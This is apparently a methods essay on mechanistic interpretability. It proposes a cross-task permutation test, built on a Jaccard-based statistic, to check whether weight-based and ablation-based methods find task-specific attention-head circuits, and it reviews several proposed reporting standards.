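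| Relation | Intact model | Relation's heads removed | Random heads removed | Control tasks, intact | Control tasks, relation's heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 100% | 24% | 100% | 90% | 92% |
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89% | 90% |
| Object to category | 78% | 39% | 68% | 90% | 87% |
| Noun to pronoun | 88% | 46% | 86% | 90% | 88% |

This is good evidence that a weight-based method can discriminate when given a task as input. The result was weaker for turning adjectives into comparatives, where accuracy on the control tasks fell from 92% to 63%. The choice of control tasks also made the test easier, because the developers used a control relation only if it shared fewer than 15% of the target relation's heads. If MAPS had returned the same heads for two relations, that pair would have been excluded. The study described here therefore keeps every pair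 of tasks, whatever the overlap.

A score that takes no task input can't identify a task's heads by itself, so it has to be combined with a method that can. For example, one could use MAPS to pick five heads that promote the task's answers, then add the earlier heads with the strongest projection-kernel links to them. To check that the kernel contributes, one would repeat the study with random heads from the same layers in place of the linked ones. If discrimination doesn't fall, it came from MAPS alone.

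Several convenient ways of choosing the weight-based circuits would leak the ablation results into them, such as starting the search from a head in the published circuit or training a classifier on circuits that ablation found. The results also leak, less obviously, if the researcher groups heads by their weights and then assigns each task the group that best matches its ablation-based circuit. Suppose there are ten groups of 20 heads, all chosen at random. A group shares 2.8 heads on average with a given 20-head circuit, but the best of the ten shares about five. Same-task overlap would then be about twice different-task overlap, even though the groups contain no information about any task.

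### Running both methods

MAPS examines only what a head writes, so it can't find heads that steer other heads, such as the S-inhibition heads. For a fair comparison, the ablation-based method should also measure only direct effects on the output, as path patching does. Any conclusion will then apply only to the heads that write the answer, not to the whole circuit.

Most people in the field know the published IOI circuit, so blinding is difficult. The researcher can instead choose all settings on a practice task outside the study, such as subject-verb agreement, and then freeze them. These settings include $k$, the type of ablation and the treatment of heads that suppress the answer. A colleague can replace the task names with codes until the overlaps are final, so that nobody is tempted to rerun a method because its IOI list lacks head 9.9.

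Every circuit should contain the same number of heads, here 20, because unequal sizes can make methods appear to discriminate between tasks when they don't. For example, if both methods choose heads at random but return 40 for one task and ten for another, the average Jaccard index is about 0.10 for the same task and 0.06 for different tasks, because lists of similar size can overlap more. If fewer than 20 heads have a MAPS score above zero for some task, all the lists should be shortened to that number, since heads tied at zero would fill the remaining places arbitrarily. Repeating the analysis with ten and 30 heads is useful, but the plan should specify one size for the main result.

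### The statistic and its exact test

Let $A_i$ be the weight-based circuit for task $i$, $B_j$ the ablation-based circuit for task $j$, and $J$ their Jaccard index. With $T$ tasks, the statistic is the mean same-task agreement minus the mean different-task agreement:

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i} J(A_i, B_i) - \frac{1}{T(T-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} J(A_i, B_j).$$

If either method returns the same circuit for every task, $D$ is exactly zero. For example, if every $B_j$ is the same list, the same-task entry in each row of the table equals the other entries in that row. A positive $D$ therefore requires both methods' circuits to vary with the task in matching ways. A $D$ near zero doesn't show which method failed, so the researcher would next measure how much each method's own circuits overlap across tasks.

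To test $D$, one shuffles the task labels on one method's circuits. If the labels carry no information, the true pairing of $A$'s circuits with $B$'s is no better than any other. There are $T!$ pairings, few enough to try them all. The p-value is the share of pairings, including the true one, whose $D$ is at least as high as the observed value. It can't be lower than $1/T!$:

| Distinct tasks | Possible pairings | Lowest possible p-value |
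|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.001 |

A test is therefore impossible with one circuit, because there is only one way to pair it and no different-task agreement to subtract. Two circuits are hardly better, because even a complete two-task table could not give a p-value below 0.5. Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity* lists an overlap of about 0.67, which it calls an estimate, between patching and the weight classifier for IOI, and an overlap of about 0 between a weight-based circuit and an EAP circuit for subject-verb agreement. It gives no overlaps between different tasks.

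The test needs at least four tasks to reach significance at the 5% level, and with only four, the true pairing must beat all 23 others. With five tasks, the result is still significant if up to five other pairings match or beat the true one, so a fifth task is worth adding if the model has another suitable one.

### A worked example

Here are invented results for the four tasks. Rows are weight-based circuits and columns are ablation-based circuits.

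| | IOI | Country-capital | Hypernymy | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | **0.29** | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Country-capital | 0.11 | **0.25** | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Hypernymy | 0.08 | 0.21 | **0.25** | 0.05 |
| Gender bias | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.11 | **0.21** |

The four same-task values average 0.25, which corresponds to eight shared heads out of 20. The 12 different-task values average 0.11, so $D$ is 0.14. Each same-task value is the highest in its row, so no other pairing can have as high a $D$. Swapping country-capital and hypernymy gives the next highest, 0.11. The p-value is 1/24, or 0.042.

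The two highest different-task values, 0.18 and 0.21, are for country-capital and hypernymy, which also fits the prediction about related tasks. Random lists of 20 heads would have an average index of 0.07, so the other different-task values make a large common pool of important heads unlikely.

The p-value applies to the whole table, not to the IOI row alone. In that row, the same-task value would be the highest of four by chance a quarter of the time, and testing the row by itself at the 5% level would take 20 tasks. A researcher with four tasks can say that the two methods distinguish among these tasks, but has much weaker evidence about any one circuit.

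The result also doesn't show what the methods are responding to. MAPS receives names for IOI and countries for country-capital, and the prompts for the ablation-based method contain the same kinds of words. Both methods might only be separating heads that handle names from heads that handle places. The earlier comparison task, in which "Mary" should lead to "Smith", would test this. MAPS would probably fail this test, since it would look for name-copying heads in both cases.

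A task-blind pair that shares 14 of 20 heads whatever the tasks has a Jaccard index of 14/26, or 0.54, in all 16 cells of its table. Its agreement on IOI is nearly twice as high as in the worked example, but $D$ is zero and the p-value is 1 because all 24 pairings tie.

### What each outcome supports

A significant $D$ shows that the methods distinguish tasks, but it doesn't show that the selected heads have a large effect on those tasks. To test that, the researcher compares each circuit's effect on its own task with the effect of null circuits on the same task, preferably null circuits matched on general importance. In the table below, "high" agreement means high relative to how well each method agrees with itself on new prompts or token pairs.

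| Same-task agreement | Discrimination | Matched null circuits | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Beaten | Both methods find parts that matter for the particular task, among the tasks tested |
| High | Yes | Not beaten | Both methods respond to a difference between the tasks, perhaps only vocabulary |
| High | No | Beaten | The parts matter for these tasks, which may share them |
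| High | No | Not beaten | The methods agree on generally important parts or share a bias |
| Low | Yes | Beaten | The methods find different parts of each task's circuit, and the few they share have the best support |
| Low | Yes | Not beaten | There is a weak task-related signal, too weak to name a circuit |
| Low | No | Beaten | Each method finds parts that matter, but the comparison doesn't tie them to a task |
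| Low | No | Not beaten | Neither method has support |

*Construct Validity* suggests calling a result "Convergent but non-discriminant" when methods agree but the circuit isn't specific to its task. That label fits the two rows with high agreement and no discrimination.

Two methods can agree little on the circuit for a task and still distinguish it from circuits for other tasks. Li and Subramani report something close to this. For circuits of individual neurons, EAP-IG and RelP had a mean Jaccard index of only 0.16 on the same task, but neuron circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped at all, apart from those for the two sets of science questions. So neuron circuits pass the strict comparison from the multitrait-multimethod matrix that circuits of heads and whole MLPs failed. Someone who looked only at same-task agreement would have preferred the circuits of whole components, which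 had a mean index of 0.23. Both methods run the model, so this isn't evidence about weight-based methods.

### When the test finds no discrimination

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that the methods are task-blind, because noise could also cause it. To measure the noise, the researcher splits the prompts and the token pairs in half, runs each method on both halves, and computes the overlap between its two lists of heads. Suppose 14 of a method's 20 heads are stable and the other six change at random. Its two lists for the same task will have a Jaccard index of about 0.56. A second method with the same 14 stable heads would also agree with the first at about 0.56, so even two methods that find the same circuit can't be expected to agree more than that. If the overlap between halves is as low as 0.2, the researcher needs more prompts or a more stable method before drawing any conclusion.

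Noise can't explain every failure. For circuits of heads and whole MLPs, Li and Subramani found that a median of 88.6% of the components in EAP-IG's circuit for a single prompt appeared in its circuits for at least half of the task's prompts. These circuits were stable across prompts but barely specific to the task. EAP-IG's neuron circuits were much more specific, but a median of only 3.9% of their components recurred this often.

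Shared parts are another possible cause. If the two highest off-diagonal values in the worked example rose from 0.18 and 0.21 to 0.29 and 0.25, swapping country-capital and hypernymy would score higher than the true pairing. The p-value would double to 2/24, or 0.083, although the methods would still separate IOI and gender bias from everything else. The researcher had predicted that country-capital and hypernymy would be related, so it would be reasonable to report that the methods can't separate those two tasks. The researcher would need new evidence to explain an unexpected overlap between IOI and gender bias the same way.

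A follow-up experiment can test whether shared components explain a circuit's low specificity. Li and Subramani split pairs of circuits into the components that both tasks shared and those exclusive to one, then ablated each set separately. If two tasks merely share some components, ablating the exclusive ones should still reduce accuracy most on their own task. This held for addition, where ablating the exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, ablating the exclusive components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on their own, or more. Shared components therefore can't fully explain the low specificity of those circuits.

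### Proposed reporting standards

Several recent proposals would make claims about circuits easier to check, but most would let a task-blind pair through.

*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud) proposes the Predict-Intervene-Validate pipeline. A researcher first registers a prediction and tests it blind on new models, then intervenes on the proposed mechanism with controls, and finally checks whether the claim holds under new conditions without changing any settings. Bugaud applied this to a mechanism in small recurrent networks. The blind prediction reached an AUROC of 0.97 on 300 new models, and 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds, which shows that the procedure can reject a claim. But none of the three stages requires a second task. A researcher could predict that a set of generally important heads will matter for IOI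 in a new model, confirm it by ablation, and confirm it again on unfamiliar IOI sentences.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results, and gradually turn what they learn into guidelines. Their example guidelines include running methods on null baselines and testing them on networks with known mechanisms. They also recommend benchmarks with several tasks, but a method can run on several tasks without anyone comparing its circuits across them. One of their warning signs, about specificity, is that changes outside the proposed circuit affect the behaviour as much as changes inside it. That check compares different parts of the model on one task, so heads that are important across many tasks would pass.

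Lin and Liu ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain what changes if the assumptions fail. In their audit of 30 papers, between 19 and 26 treated a measure such as faithfulness as causal support without separately stating the assumptions. The range depends on how they settled disagreements between the two coders. Their proposal doesn't require a cross-task test either. For activation patching, they suggest the assumptions that the circuit is complete, that patching doesn't activate parallel routes, and that the metric reflects the behaviour of interest. An author could add the assumption that the circuit isn't general-purpose, but could still meet the requirement by testing a different one.

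Of the four proposals, only Mechanistic Validity explicitly requires a second task, though its pages set different standards. *Construct Validity* asks for a related task and accepts any positive selectivity ratio. *Criterion C3 — Task Specificity* asks for an unrelated task and suggests that the circuit should score at least twice as high on its own task as on the other, or no better than chance on the other. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.80 on its own task and 0.75 on another has a selectivity ratio of 0.06, so it meets the first standard, but it fails the second because 0.80/0.75 is only 1.07. The best rule would combine the stricter ratio, which is more useful, with a related task, which makes the test harder.

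Mechanistic Validity treats agreement separately, in *Criterion C5 — Convergent Validity*, which requires two different kinds of method to reach a Jaccard index of about 0.5 on the same circuit. The task-blind pair, at 0.54, would pass, while the discriminating pair in the worked example, at 0.25, would fail. Mechanistic Validity's *measurement theory* page warns that if patching and weight analysis pick the same heads for every task, their agreement reflects a shared bias. *Construct Validity* includes an inequality that compares same-task with different-task agreement, but its pass condition mentions only the 0.5 threshold.

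The order of the framework's verdicts partly makes up for this. In Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, a claim must beat a random control to reach the second of five tiers, show specificity to reach the third, and agreement between methods to reach the fourth. A claim can't skip a tier, so agreement can't compensate for missing specificity. By these standards, Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* names task specificity as the weakest part of the argument that the IOI circuit is a well-defined entity.

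### Cost and the shortage of known circuits

Studying several tasks takes little computing in the design above. Patching 144 heads on 200 prompt pairs for each of four tasks takes 115,200 patched runs of a small model, far fewer than patching every edge for one task. In a large model, a gradient method such as EAP-IG, which Li and Subramani ran on 1,000 examples per task, would replace the patching. Most of the extra work is writing prompts, choosing corruptions and checking that the model can do each task, and later studies can reuse all of it.

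The test compares the methods only with each other, so it doesn't need tasks whose circuits are already understood. This answers a more serious objection, that researchers understand too few circuits to test methods on many tasks. The researcher has to know that the tasks differ, but not which heads perform them. Tasks without a published circuit even have an advantage, because nobody can tune a method to match the expected heads. However, a significant result can't show that any circuit is correct, since both methods could miss the same parts of every circuit. Measuring correctness requires models with planted circuits.

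The shortage matters more for weight-based scores that have only been compared with known circuits. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* acknowledges that the kernel doesn't directly identify what a head does, so someone has to devise a selection rule before the kernel can be tested on other tasks. MAPS already has a selection rule, but only for relations that single-token pairs can express.

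Lan and colleagues consider two further objections, that standards come too early for a young field and that they may discourage new methods. They reply that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. A cross-task requirement can be both. In an exploratory paper, authors could report one circuit and say that they haven't tested discrimination, but they would need the additional tasks to claim that they had found the circuit for a particular task. The requirement could still become a formality if authors chose only distant tasks, such as arithmetic for an IOI circuit, so the plan should specify the tasks as well as the predictions.
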